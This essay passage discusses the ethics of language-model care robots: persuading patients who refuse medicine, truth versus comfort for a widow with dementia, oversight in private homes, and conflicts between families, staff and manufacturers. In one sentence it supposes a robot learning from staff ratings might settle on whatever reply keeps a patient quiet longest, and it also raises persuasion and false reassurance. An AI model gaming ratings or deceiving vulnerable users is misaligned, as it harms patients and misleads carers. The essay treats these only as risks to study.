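Some older objections to care robots no longer apply. *Designing robots with care*, a University of Twente article about van Wynsberghe's work, includes the objection that a robot can't talk a patient who refuses medicine into taking it. A language model can have that conversation, and may be persuasive. This makes it more important to decide when the robot should accept a refusal. The Andersons' robot had thresholds that a family could inspect and dispute. A language model's decision depends on its training and instructions, and its explanation may not show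 what caused the decision.

A companion robot sometimes also has to choose between comforting someone and telling them the truth. One assistant liked the idea of a robot that would answer the same question again and again, because doing so herself irritated her. Suppose a widow with dementia asks every hour when her husband will be home. The robot could tell her that he died, which may upset her each time. It could say that he'll be back soon, which is false, or it could ask her what he is like. Care workers face the same choice, but they may know her well and can see how she takes the answer. If the robot learns from staff ratings, it may settle on whichever reply keeps her quiet longest.

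A companion in a private home has less oversight, because there may be nobody else in the room to notice a bad answer. This is more dangerous if the user mentions chest pain and the device continues with small talk. A manufacturer shouldn't rely on conversation alone to decide when to call for help. It could add a separate emergency button and test the device on the vague ways people describe symptoms. Leineweber and colleagues also note that a robot can make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology, which becomes a serious problem when the robot breaks down.

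Better understanding will not settle disagreements between the people involved. Suppose a woman asks a robot for her walking frame at 3 a.m. Her daughter has asked the home to prevent another fall, the night worker wants her to wait ten minutes, and the manufacturer has instructed the robot's model to avoid anything that could cause an injury. The model might describe all four positions accurately, but someone still has to decide which comes first. Leineweber and colleagues list conflicts between groups among the questions the ethical literature leaves unsettled.

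In *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021) criticise van Wynsberghe's method for concentrating on the carer and the person receiving care. They argue that once a robot uses AI, designers must also consider the companies that supply it. In the example, the manufacturer's instruction could override the woman's wishes even if her daughter and the night worker came to agree with her.

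A home that asks residents in advance how much risk they accept should therefore check, before buying the robot, whether the manufacturer's instructions let the home follow their answers.
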